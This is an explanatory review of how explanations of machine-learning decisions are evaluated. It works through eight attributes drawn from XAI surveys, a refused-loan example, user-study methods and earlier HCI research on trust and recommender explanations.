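# Eight attributes for judging explanations of machine-learning decisions, and their use in user studies

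## What it means to rate an explanation of a machine-learning decision

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that let people understand why an AI system produced an output. Much of it concerns machine-learning models, programs that learn from past examples how to turn an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a score. A large model can contain millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can learn the reason for a single decision by reading them. XAI researchers therefore produce an explanation, which is simpler than the model, to go with the decision, and then have to find out whether the explanation is good.

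An attribute is a quality on which people judge an explanation. The best-known list comes from the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), which names nine goals of explaining a model. Eight of these, including trustworthiness and interactivity, recur as attributes of a good explanation. The survey also defines explainability relative to an audience. Details that make a model's working clear to a data scientist may not help a loan applicant understand it, so a rating means little unless we know who gave it.

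### One refused loan and three explanations

Take a bank that uses a model to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely an applicant is to repay. The bank lends at 0.60 and above. One applicant earns £30,000 a year, owes £8,000, missed two payments last year and has held the same job for four years. The model's estimate is 0.42, and the bank refuses the loan. (Most figures in this example are made up for illustration.)

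The bank could explain the refusal with a feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its influence on the output. SHAP, a common method, takes the difference between this applicant's estimate and the model's average output, here 0.65, and divides it among the inputs.

| Input | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Income | £30,000 | −0.12 |
| Existing debt | £8,000 | −0.09 |
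| Missed payments last year | 2 | −0.06 |
| Years in current job | 4 | +0.04 |

The contributions sum to −0.23, the change from 0.65 to 0.42. SHAP calculates an input's contribution by comparing the model's output with and without that input for every combination of the other inputs, then taking a weighted average of the differences.

A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the input that would have changed the output. For example, this applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 and everything else the same. The income figure comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who also give a general form: the model returned score *p* because certain variables had values *v*; if they had had values *v′*, with all other variables constant, it would have returned *p′*. Ideally *v′* differs from *v* as little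 as possible. Several counterfactuals can hold at once (paying off the debt might also have been enough), and Wachter and colleagues think a varied set often helps more than the single smallest change, because the person may be unable to make that change. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that an applicant can rely on the advice only if the bank still uses the same model when they come back.

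The bank could also describe a similar past borrower, who had an income of £31,000, debts of £7,500 and one missed payment, and who did not repay. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote such explanations for experiments on how just automated decisions seem to people. In one, a driver who did not qualify for the cheapest insurance tier reads about a previous customer of nearly the same age, mileage and record who had an accident within a year. The comparison is concrete but does not show which similarities mattered to the model. Some people reject the comparison altogether. One participant, considering a refused promotion, objected that a colleague's poor performance did not mean the next person would perform badly.

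Which of these explanations is best depends on who is asking. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar bank as an example. A loan officer checking a recommendation can compare the applicant with similar past applicants. A refused applicant wants to know which factors to change. A bank executive wants to know how the model behaves across all applications, which none of the three explanations above shows because each concerns a single decision.

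### The model, the explanation and the reader

Someone who rates the counterfactual explanation 4 out of 5 may be reacting to the bank's model, the explanation, or what they gained from reading it. Studies often don't distinguish between these.

A model's accuracy and fairness don't depend on the explanation that comes with it. If the model relies on poor reasons, a faithful explanation shows them, and readers may rate the explanation lower as a result. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, warn that the model's quality can skew an evaluation in this way and that researchers rarely acknowledge it.

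The most important property of the explanation that doesn't depend on its reader is faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects what the model computed. The bank can check the counterfactual's faithfulness without a reader by entering an income of £45,000, leaving the other inputs unchanged, and seeing whether the estimate reaches 0.60.

An explanation can also be rated by its effect on the person who reads it. *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Speith and Langer, 2023) divides this effect into what the reader comes to understand and the outcomes that people hope will follow, such as warranted trust or better decisions. A good result at one step does not guarantee a good result at the next. For example, trust can rise merely because having an explanation makes a decision look justified, even if the reader's understanding has not improved.

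Readers can also misread a faithful explanation. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit model that was right 73% of the time. Participants generally read correctly what an explanation contained, but when asked for something it did not contain, they often answered with a plausible assumption. Most people would make the same mistake with the table above, taking the −0.12 beside income to mean that earning more would raise the estimate. That may well be true, but the attribution does not establish it, because SHAP divides up the applicant's current score and does not test a different income.

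### Attribute, goal and measure

In XAI, "informativeness" can mean a goal that explaining a model should serve or an attribute of a particular explanation. Discussing the goal, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues argue that the problem a model solves differs from the problem its user faces. The bank's model estimates repayment, while the applicant has to decide whether to appeal, reapply later or try another lender, and needs a good deal of information to relate the model's estimate to that decision. An explanation has the attribute if it gives the user information about the model that bears on the user's own decision.

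A measure is the question, task or calculation that gives an attribute a number in a particular study. Researchers need one because neither the goal nor the attribute comes with a number, and they have a lot of freedom in choosing it.

The easiest method is to ask participants to rate the explanation. They might rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree that it has sufficient detail, an item in a published questionnaire that Speith and Langer quote. *How much informative is your XAI?* (2023) proposes a task instead. Non-experts interact with a system, and the score combines the number of rules they learned about each feature, the weight of that feature, and the model's accuracy. The design also counts correct answers to what-if questions about a robot's decisions and records satisfaction separately.

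*Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (2023) does without participants. It defines predictive informativeness as the mutual information between the model's result *Y* and the explanation *E*:

I(Y; E) = H(Y) − H(Y | E)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the result before one sees the explanation, and H(Y | E) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the bank refuses half of all applicants, the uncertainty beforehand is one bit. Suppose every refused applicant is told "your application was unsuccessful" and every accepted applicant gets a different sentence. The sentence removes all uncertainty about the result, so it scores one bit, the maximum. But a refused applicant learns nothing to act on, would probably rate the sentence 1 out of 5 for detail, and would learn no rules from it. A paper could use the term "informativeness" for any of the three measures, whether bits, rated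 detail or rules learned.

### Three kinds of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by how much they involve people and real tasks. Most later research uses this scheme.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher computes a formal property that stands in for an explanation's quality, such as how few inputs it mentions, without testing the explanation on people. This costs little and needs no ethics approval, but its value depends on how well the property represents quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask, for instance, how one would compare a model that uses few features with a model that uses few typical examples. They recommend functionally-grounded evaluation mainly when experiments with people have already validated the type of model, when a method is still immature, or when experiments on people would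 be unethical.

Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task. Lay participants might choose the better of two explanations of a fictional loan decision, or predict what the model will do with a new application. Researchers can recruit many lay participants cheaply and control the conditions, but the task differs somewhat from actual lending.

In application-grounded evaluation, people use explanations in their actual work. For example, loan officers decide on applications with the explanation in front of them, and the researcher checks whether they catch more errors or discriminate less. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the result with how well explanations written by humans help with the same task. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence but is the most expensive. Its results cannot simply be inferred from cheaper evaluations, since Sokol and Vogt note that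 realistic evaluations can produce very different results from simplified ones.

Few papers evaluate explanations with people of either sort. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched for papers with keywords about explainability and interpretability and found 18,254. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people took part in an evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, included a human study. The search was broad, and many of those papers were presumably not meant to test an explanation, but the number is still very small. Some researchers now try using AI models in place of participants. One prompt in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) instructs a model to pretend to be a study participant with some technical knowledge of machine learning. This approach falls outside the 2017 scheme because a model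 does the task meant for a person.

### The parts of a user study

A user study compares conditions, which are versions of the same experience that differ in one respect. In an online experiment, Binns and colleagues randomly assigned 325 people in the UK to five groups of 65. Four groups read about automated decisions, each with a different style of explanation: the influence of each input, the changes that would have altered the result, a similar past case, or statistics about people in the same demographic categories. The fifth group got no explanation. Everyone rated their agreement with five statements on a five-point scale, including that they understood the process and that it was fair.

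The fifth group is the baseline, which studies often omit. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) review 97 papers with user studies and insist on including a baseline. A study that only compares explanations with each other can show which one does best, but not whether it is better than no explanation.

Just over half of the studies in that review showed each participant one condition, and around 30% showed each participant all of them. Which design a study uses can change its result. Binns and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person's case. Style affected people's sense of justice mainly in this experiment, where they could compare the styles.

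Rating scales record what people report about themselves, while a simulation task tests people by asking them to predict the model's output on new cases. In forward simulation, the participant sees an input, usually with an explanation, and predicts the output. The correct answer is whatever the model outputs, even if the model is wrong. The term "counterfactual simulation" has two meanings. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask participants what would have to change for the model to produce a desired output, while *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the term for predicting the output after somebody else has changed the input.

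*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) provides a detailed example of forward simulation. Participants saw plots of a quantity over time, with a heatmap over the part that supposedly determined whether a simulated AI chose class A or class B. Four separate groups saw heatmaps that overlapped with the true part by 100%, 85%, 70% and 55%, respectively. The researchers then removed the heatmaps and counted how many of each participant's predictions matched the AI's classification. They removed the heatmaps because a visible explanation can give away the answer, and the score would then reflect how well participants read the explanation more than what they learned from it. Such tests are useful because, as Rong and colleagues report, what people think they understand often differs from what they can demonstrate.

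Many studies also record reliance, or whether people follow the system's advice. Suppose the bank's model advises two loan officers on the same 100 applications and is right on 80. The first officer accepts all 80 correct recommendations and rejects the 20 wrong ones. The second accepts 60 of the correct ones and all 20 wrong ones. Both agree with the model 80% of the time, yet the first makes 100 correct decisions and the second only 60. Because the overall agreement rate doesn't distinguish these cases, a careful study separately counts how often people follow wrong advice (over-reliance) and reject correct advice (under-reliance).

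### Reliability and construct validity

Any of these measures can fail in two ways, one of which is by being unreliable. A measure is reliable if it gives about the same value when the thing it measures has not changed. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the score was unreliable.

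Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the quality it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach describe American health programmes that were meant to enrol the patients with the greatest care needs and used predicted care costs to identify them. But costs also depend on whether a patient can get care. Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs, and only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black. A model could predict costs consistently and still be a poor measure of need.

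A measure has to be reliable to be valid, but reliability alone is not enough, as *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes, drawing on the theory of psychological testing. Questionnaires about explanations can be reliable without being valid. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for spotting fake reviews, participants rated several qualities, each through a group of related questions. Answers within each group agreed well. Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of such agreement with a maximum of 1, ranged from .71 to .88. But answers also agreed across groups that were supposed to measure different qualities. Many pairs of groups exceeded the usual cutoff of .85 to .90 on an index that approaches 1 as two scales become indistinguishable. The paper therefore treats differences between the qualities as provisional.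 Participants may have based their ratings of different qualities on one general opinion of the explanation.

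## The nine goals in the survey and the eight used as attributes

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues drew up their nine goals to sort other people's papers. The papers they read rarely agreed fully on what an explainable model should achieve, and few researchers had tried to define such goals. So they wrote a short definition of each goal, named the people it mainly serves and listed the papers that pursued it. The survey went online in 2019 and appeared in the journal *Information Fusion* in 2020. The totals below count the papers listed for each goal.

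| Goal | Main audience | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Everyone | 111 |
| Transferability | Domain experts, data scientists | 50 |
| Accessibility | Product owners, managers, people affected by decisions | 31 |
| Confidence | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators | 15 |
| Fairness | People affected by decisions, regulators | 14 |
| Trustworthiness | Domain experts, users affected by decisions | 9 |
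| Interactivity | Domain experts, people affected by decisions | 8 |
| Causality | Domain experts, managers and executives, regulators | 7 |
| Privacy awareness | People affected by decisions, regulators | 1 |

A paper can appear in several rows. (The informativeness row has 112 entries because one paper appears in it twice.)

### The goals applied to the refused loan

In the survey, trustworthiness is confidence that a model will act as intended when it faces a given problem. The bank intends its model to distinguish people who will repay from people who won't, so the loan officer wants reasons to expect that it will. The feature attribution provides some, because income, debt and missed payments are sensible things for a lending model to weigh. But it doesn't show how often applicants with an estimate near 0.42 fail to repay. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues add that a trustworthy model need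 not be explainable, and that inducing trust may not be enough to make a model explainable.

The goal of causality is to find cause-and-effect relations among the variables. According to the survey, a model learns only correlations, so an explanation of it can suggest a causal relation to test, or support one that another method has found, but can't prove one. The applicant's income lowered the model's estimate by 0.12, perhaps because a low income makes repayments hard to keep up, or perhaps because low earners in the bank's records tended to have insecure work and stopped paying when they lost their jobs. Doshi-Velez and Kim define causality more strictly. Under their definition, when someone alters an input, the change that the model predicts must also happen in the real system. The bank's advice about a £45,000 income is then causal only if the pay rise would make the applicant more likely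 to repay, not just raise the model's estimate to 0.60.

Transferability covers two benefits of understanding a model. One is knowing where the model stops working. A data scientist who sees that the estimate depends on years in the current job might decide not to use the model for self-employed applicants. The other is applying that understanding to a different problem. The bank might use what it has learned about missed payments to build a new model for credit cards.

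Informativeness is the only goal that the survey assigns to every audience. For example, the refused applicant needs information to choose a next step, and the loan officer needs enough to decide whether to overrule the model.

Confidence here is a property of the model, not a person's feeling of certainty. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of robustness and stability, and they want an explainable model to contain information about it. Suppose the bank retrained its model on a slightly different sample of past borrowers and this applicant's estimate moved from 0.42 to 0.63, so that the applicant would now get the loan. None of the bank's three explanations (the feature attribution, the counterfactual and the similar past borrower) would have shown the loan officer that the estimate was so unstable.

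For fairness, an explanation should show which relations affect a result, so that people can judge them ethically, and should expose bias in the data. A regulator might closely examine the use of years in the current job, which could count against people who left work to raise children.

In the survey, accessibility means that explanations should make a model less forbidding to non-experts and let end users help improve it. An explanation that mentions two missed payments would do both if it led an applicant to notice and report that the bank had recorded one of them by mistake. Interactivity is the user's ability to tweak the model and interact with it. In a simple version, the applicant could type a different income into a web page and see the new estimate.

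Privacy awareness covers both a benefit and a danger of explanations. An explanation can help people understand what a model has captured from its data, which they need to know to tell whether it holds something private. But an explanation can also reveal private data to people who have no right to it. If the similar past borrower in the bank's explanation is a real person, the bank has told a stranger about that person's income, debts and failure to repay.

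### What the counts record

The rows list 134 different papers in total, and 111 of them (83%) are in the row for informativeness. The rows record what researchers wanted from explainability, and a paper could be included even if the researchers had never shown an explanation to a user, so the 83% doesn't show that explanations usually inform people. The rows for transferability, informativeness and accessibility all include a review of how higher-education journals used and interpreted logistic regression between 1988 and 1999.

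The smaller totals are also rough. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite two papers in their discussion of causality that they don't list in the causality row. They list Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper only under informativeness, although Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that interpretability can help people check several things, including fairness, privacy, reliability, causality and trust. Adding these three papers would raise the total for causality from 7 to 10, and adding Doshi-Velez and Kim's alone would raise the total for privacy awareness from 1 to 2. The order of the less popular goals is therefore unreliable, but corrections of this size wouldn't bring any of them near the total for informativeness.

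In a later review, *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) gathered more than 100 publications that presented XAI as necessary for meeting some need, and recorded whether each had investigated this empirically. Trust was tested most often, yet 67 publications made the claim without testing it and 11 tested it. Only two of those 11 found clear evidence for it, while three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. For fairness, 31 publications made the claim without testing it and three investigated it. Three publications, including the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, made the claim for transferability, and none tested it.

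### Lipton's five desiderata

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already described five of the nine goals: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making. Lipton called them desiderata, meaning things people hope to get from an interpretable model, and collected them because many papers declared a model interpretable without saying what that meant. Training usually optimises a simple number such as accuracy, and Lipton suggested that people ask for interpretability when that number leaves out something they care about. A bank, for example, also cares about legality and ethics, which are hard to write as a function for a computer to maximise. A later version of the paper, in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, gives an early example of an applicant refused a loan, who might want to strengthen the next application or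 to contest a flawed premise and get the decision overturned.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues follow much of Lipton's reasoning. On transferability, both papers start from the practice of splitting data into training and test sets, and both cite the same study of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. According to Lipton, the model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, which was true in the data because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less care, and the prediction would have become false. Test data wouldn't reveal the problem, because they come from the same hospital practice as the training data, but a doctor who could see how asthma affected the model's predictions might well spot it.

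Lipton's other example of a failure to transfer is credit scoring. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits and spending as before, which raises the score without changing their ability to repay. If enough people do this, the score may stop predicting repayment. The example also shows a conflict between informativeness and transferability that the survey doesn't mention. When a bank tells applicants more exactly what to change, its explanation becomes more informative, but its model becomes easier to game.

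Lipton is more sceptical about trust than the survey is. If trust is only confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. Trust might instead be a feeling of ease with a model one understands, or confidence that the model will serve the real objective, not just the one it was trained on. It might also be a willingness to hand over control, in which case it matters which cases the model gets wrong. If a lending model fails only where experienced loan officers also fail, the bank loses nothing by letting it replace them. If it fails on applications that any loan officer would judge correctly, the bank should keep a person in charge, even if the overall error rate is the same. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define trust as confidence that the model will act as intended and don't discuss the alternatives.

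In discussing fairness, Lipton considers European rules, proposed at the time, that would have let people contest automated decisions. Lipton argues that to be useful under such rules, an explanation should rest on claims that could turn out false and should offer a way to challenge them. A bank would meet this standard by telling an applicant "An income of £45,000 would have been enough", which it can check against the model, but not by saying "We considered your overall circumstances", which gives the applicant nothing to challenge.

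The survey's table lists Lipton's paper under four of the paper's five goals (trustworthiness, transferability, informativeness and fairness) but not under causality, to which Lipton devotes a whole subsection. It also lists the paper under confidence, which isn't one of the five, possibly because Lipton uses the word in asking what trust is.

The remaining goals are accessibility, interactivity and privacy awareness. For interactivity, the survey cites work on software agents and autonomous systems that explain their own behaviour. One of its two sources for accessibility is a paper by Miller, Howe and Sonenberg whose subtitle, "Beware of inmates running the asylum", refers to AI researchers who design explanations for people like themselves. Accessibility and interactivity both concern what users can do with a system, and human-computer interaction researchers already had questionnaires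 on this.

### From goals of research to attributes of a good explanation

The nine goals reappear in *A Survey of Explainable AI* (Gomes, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a discipline of "explanation engineering" for designing explainability into AI systems. Under the heading "Good Explanations", the paper states that a good explanation can give a model new attributes, and lists them. Several definitions repeat the earlier survey almost word for word, but the examples are new and show how Gomes and colleagues understand each term.

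To illustrate trustworthiness, Gomes and colleagues imagine a model that looks for cancer in medical images. One explanation for its decision could be that a clump of cells appears lighter than its surroundings, which indicates denser and possibly cancerous tissue. Another could be only that the image looks different from that of a healthy brain. They expect people to perceive the more specific explanation as more trustworthy. That perception doesn't show whether a model acts as intended, because the more specific explanation could come from the worse model.

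Their example of transferability works better. A text-to-speech model for Hindi can learn to turn each written symbol directly into a sound, because Hindi spelling follows pronunciation closely. An engineer who understands this will expect the approach to work for other Indian languages with regular spelling and to fail for English. For fairness, they describe a hiring model that favors men. Its developers remove gender from the inputs, but the model uses a substitute for it and rejects graduates of women's colleges. An explanation could reveal this. Their example of accessibility is Facebook's "Why am I seeing this post/ad?" feature, and their example of interactivity is the option to tell Facebook that one isn't interested in a topic.

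The example of causality is weak because nothing in it causes anything else. A neural network's explanation lists the wheels, doors, bonnet and bumpers as the parts by which it recognises cars, and Gomes and colleagues suggest extending the network to learn where these parts are in relation to each other. That would be knowledge of a car's layout.

A more basic difficulty with saying that an explanation gives a model these attributes is that adding an explanation does not change the model. The explanation can help someone find a problem, but the model changes only when the problem is fixed.

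Gomes and colleagues keep privacy awareness, listing it last and in the same form as the other attributes. In their example, a question-answering model was trained on letters with the address lines blanked out, but some letters also mention an address in the text. If someone asks where Bill lives and the model answers correctly, an explanation that shows the source of the answer lets the developers find the passage and remove it.

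So all nine goals return as attributes, and one has to be left out to get eight. Privacy awareness is a reasonable choice. The survey's table lists only one paper for it, a law-review article by Edwards and Veale on why a right to an explanation is probably the wrong remedy. Unlike with the other goals, explaining more can also make privacy worse, as with the similar past borrower. The remaining eight are trustworthiness, causality, transferability, informativeness, confidence, fairness, accessibility and interactivity.

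No particular set of eight is standard, and other researchers have left out different goals. *An Explainable Intelligence Driven Query Prioritization Using Balanced Decision Tree Approach* (Mishra, Tripathy and colleagues, 2021), a paper on predicting anxiety, stress and depression, also describes eight elements, but it keeps privacy and omits confidence. *Generating and leveraging explanations of AI/ML models in materials and manufacturing research* (Braham, Ruddock and Hardin, 2025) uses only fairness, informativeness, transferability, trustworthiness and causality. *Explainable AI* (2021) has four objectives, including transparency, which isn't among the nine.

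The meanings of the goals also change from one paper to the next. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues want users to have enough information to avoid "misconception pitfalls". In Mishra and colleagues' version, the information helps to avoid local minima, which are points where a training procedure can get stuck before it finds the best solution. Avoiding them has nothing to do with what a user understands. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey for the insurance industry, turns Lipton's desiderata into criteria for an interpretable model. One criterion is that the model can adapt to slightly different situations, which many models that nobody can interpret also do well.

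### How the definitions overlap

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define trustworthiness as confidence in whether a model will act as intended. Confidence is also a separate goal on their list, defined as robustness and stability, but substituting that definition gives "the robustness and stability of whether a model will act as intended", which makes no sense. Confidence must therefore have its ordinary meaning here, of somebody being sure. That makes trustworthiness depend on a person's attitude, when it is supposed to be a fact about the model. A smooth sales pitch could make a loan officer confident that a poor model will act as intended, and the definition gives no grounds for saying that the officer is wrong. Braham and colleagues avoid this problem by defining trustworthiness as the justification for how much trust to give a model, which a sales pitch does not provide.

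The survey acknowledges that trustworthiness is not easy to quantify and proposes no measure of it. Later researchers have not settled what it is. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, notes that some publications call trustworthiness a main goal of XAI while others call XAI a part of trustworthiness. According to the manifesto, nobody can specify the relationship until researchers make clear which property each term refers to. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) treats stability, fairness and interactivity, three other concerns on the survey's list, as parts of trustworthiness.

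The survey's main statement about confidence is that one should always assess it in a model that is expected to be reliable, which leaves open how to recognise it. *The Role of XAI in Transforming Aeronautics and Aerospace Systems* (Cantero, Galafate and colleagues, 2024) repeats the survey's sentence as its whole entry for the term. For Langer and colleagues, confidence means making people feel confident when they use a system, which is the opposite of what the survey means. Using the word "reliability" instead doesn't necessarily help. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of medical imaging, explains reliability as the reliability and stability of a model's explanations and predictions. That definition is partly circular, and it combines the stability of explanations with that of predictions, although a model can make stable predictions while its explanations vary.

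Confidence also overlaps with transferability. Gomes and colleagues illustrate confidence with a model that recognises a dog only if the dog's face fills at least 10% of the picture. Someone who knows this can predict that the model will fail on a collage of small photographs. Knowing where a model will fail is also the survey's definition of transferability.

The survey's table shows a similar pattern. Of the 50 papers listed under transferability, 38 are also listed under informativeness, and six of the eight listed under interactivity are also listed under accessibility. This overlap makes it hard to find research that pursued one goal without the other, but it doesn't prove that the two goals are the same, since a paper can have more than one goal.

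Informativeness, the most popular goal, has two meanings in a single paragraph of the survey. The survey first states that an explainable model should give information about the problem being tackled. It then reports that in most of the papers the goal is information about the model's inner relations, obtained for instance by extracting simple rules from the model. Rules that reproduce the bank's model perfectly might not help the applicant decide whether to appeal, and general advice on managing debt might help the applicant without revealing anything about the model. The total of 111 papers mostly reflects demand for information about the model.

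### Qualities of models and qualities of explanations

Several of the nine goals, such as stability, describe the model itself and would apply even if nobody explained it. Transferability partly does too, since whether a model works on self-employed applicants doesn't depend on what the data scientist knows about it. Cantero and colleagues explicitly present all nine as properties of AI models, but their claim that these properties reveal how understandable and explainable a model is doesn't follow. A bank's model that refused everyone under 30 and lent to everyone else would be very easy to understand but very unfair.

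The distinction matters most for fairness, because so many people expect explanations to deliver it. *Beyond XAI* (2023) reports that of 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability, 26 also discuss fairness. It also notes that numerous critics say many XAI techniques lack essential functions for detecting bias. An explanation may reveal that a model relies on gender or a substitute for it, but much of what makes lending fair or unfair lies outside the model. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) lists the framing of the problem, the sourcing of data and differences in power among the things XAI can't address at all. For example, an explanation of an individual refusal won't show whether the bank advertises its loans only in wealthy districts.

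Explanations can themselves be unfair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) criticises earlier surveys for treating fairness only as something that explanations help to achieve, and argues that the fairness of explanations deserves separate study. The bank might treat men and women identically in its decisions but give women explanations that reflect the model less accurately, so that a woman who followed the advice would be more likely to be refused again than a man who did the same. The survey's definition concerns fairness in the model, so it would not count this as unfair, whereas a definition that concerned the explanation would. When a study reports that an explanation scored well on fairness, the reader needs to know which definition the study used.

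### Sorting purposes by audience

The list's definitions are loose, but its column of audiences is useful because it shows who wants what from an explanation, and therefore which qualities an evaluator can ignore. According to the survey, transferability matters mainly to domain experts and data scientists. The refused applicant has no use for it, so the bank shouldn't mark down the counterfactual for teaching the applicant nothing about where the model fails. It also shouldn't reject a technical report for its data scientists just because applicants would find it inaccessible. The regulator wants evidence about confidence, causality and fairness across many decisions. If the bank tried to maximise every quality in a single explanation, the result would probably suit none of these audiences.

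Sorting by audience is also consistent with later work in the field. *A Peircean framework for explainable and human-centred artificial intelligence* argues that explainability cannot be understood apart from the audience, the purpose and the context. Langer and colleagues base their five groups of people (users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators) on the survey's audiences.

The sorting holds up quite well for fairness. Both the survey and Langer and colleagues assign it to people affected by decisions and to regulators. Braham and colleagues order their five goals from those that motivate the public to those that motivate practitioners, and they put fairness at the public end. Transferability is less clear-cut, though both the survey and Langer and colleagues associate it with people who have technical knowledge. They disagree about trustworthiness. The survey assigns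 it to domain experts and affected users, while Langer and colleagues assign it to regulators and list trust separately as a concern of users and deployers. Braham and colleagues place it near the practitioners' end. None of these assignments comes from asking the audiences. Langer and colleagues admit that when a paper didn't name a group, they chose one mostly by common sense.

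## Earlier lists and questionnaires from human-computer interaction

Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, were asking users about trust and explanations long before the 2019 survey. Three of the eight attributes have clear roots in their work: trustworthiness, informativeness and interactivity. Accessibility has some roots there too. HCI research also led to questionnaires that XAI studies still use, although none matches the list of eight.

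### Trust in automation

Research on trust in machines started with industrial plants, ships and aircraft, where misplaced trust can be fatal. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake, rejecting automatic controllers and losing whatever benefit the controllers offered.

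Muir, who was publishing on trust in machines by 1987, based a model of it on research on trust between people. In this model, an operator first finds a machine predictable, then dependable, and finally has faith that it will cope with new situations. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested the model in two experiments in which operators supervised a simulated industrial process and could use the automation or take control by hand. The operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered the ratings, even if it had no effect on overall system performance. Operators used the automation they trusted and monitored it less.

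The predicted order didn't hold up. According to *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, a later paper that re-examines the model, the results suggested that faith comes first. This could matter for XAI because participants in a short online study have little time to learn whether a system is predictable, so their trust ratings may mostly reflect faith.

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, and an operator can trust a machine without using it, for instance because there is no time to switch it on. A trust rating therefore can't replace a record of how often people follow the system's advice.

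Lee and See also explain calibration, which they credit partly to Muir. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Suppose the bank's model is right about 95% of salaried applicants and 60% of self-employed ones, and a loan officer rates their trust in it at 8 out of 10 for the first group and 7 for the second. The officer's trust drops too little for such a large difference in accuracy, which Lee and See call poor resolution.

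For trustworthiness, this work adds a comparison between a person's attitude to a machine and how well the machine performs. The survey's definition does not separate the two. Judged by calibration, an explanation succeeds when it brings trust closer to the model's reliability. For a poor model, that means lowering trust, so a study that reports only that an explanation raised trust hasn't shown that the explanation was good.

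### Aims of explanations in recommender systems

Recommender systems suggest things such as films or products, often with a short reason. In *Explaining Recommendations*, Tintarev and Masthoff ask what makes such an explanation good and identify seven benefits it might bring. *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* lists seven aims: transparency, scrutability, trust, effectiveness, persuasiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness means helping users to make good decisions, and efficiency means helping them to decide quickly. Scrutability is the user's ability to tell the system it has made a mistake.

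These aims can conflict. Someone might read "Everyone is talking about this film", expect to give it five stars, then watch it and give it two. The explanation was persuasive but not effective. "Slow drama, three hours long" might have helped them decide not to watch it. The paper therefore argues that evaluators must always state which aim they are investigating and choose their measure accordingly. It looks particularly at the trade-off between effectiveness and satisfaction.

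Effectiveness is closest to informativeness but harder to achieve, because an explanation can contain information that bears on the applicant's decision without improving that decision, for example if the applicant misreads it. To measure effectiveness, a researcher has to find out what the applicant did next and how it turned out. Scrutability is an early version of interactivity. It is narrower because it requires that users be able to correct the system, not just explore it.

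Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI*, adapt a different framework from recommender research. It separates the system's actual properties from users' perceptions of them, and both from the user's overall experience. They had to add a component for the quality of the explanation, because a recommender picks something that already exists, such as a film, while an XAI method generates something new. They also found that most papers mention trade-offs between properties without measuring them. They knew of only one study that had found such trade-offs, and it didn't use explanations from XAI methods.

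### Explanatory debugging

In explanatory debugging, an approach from Kulesza and colleagues, a system shows the user how it reached a prediction, the user corrects it, and the system learns from the correction. *Visualization for Recommendation Explainability* (2023) quotes three of their 2015 principles for explanations in such systems: "Be Sound", "Be Complete" and "Don't Overwhelm". A sound explanation contains nothing false about the model, which is close to what XAI researchers now call faithfulness. A complete one leaves nothing out. As models grow, it becomes harder to give a complete explanation without overwhelming the user. The bank could list the contribution of every input to a model with four inputs, but few people would read the same list for a model with 400.

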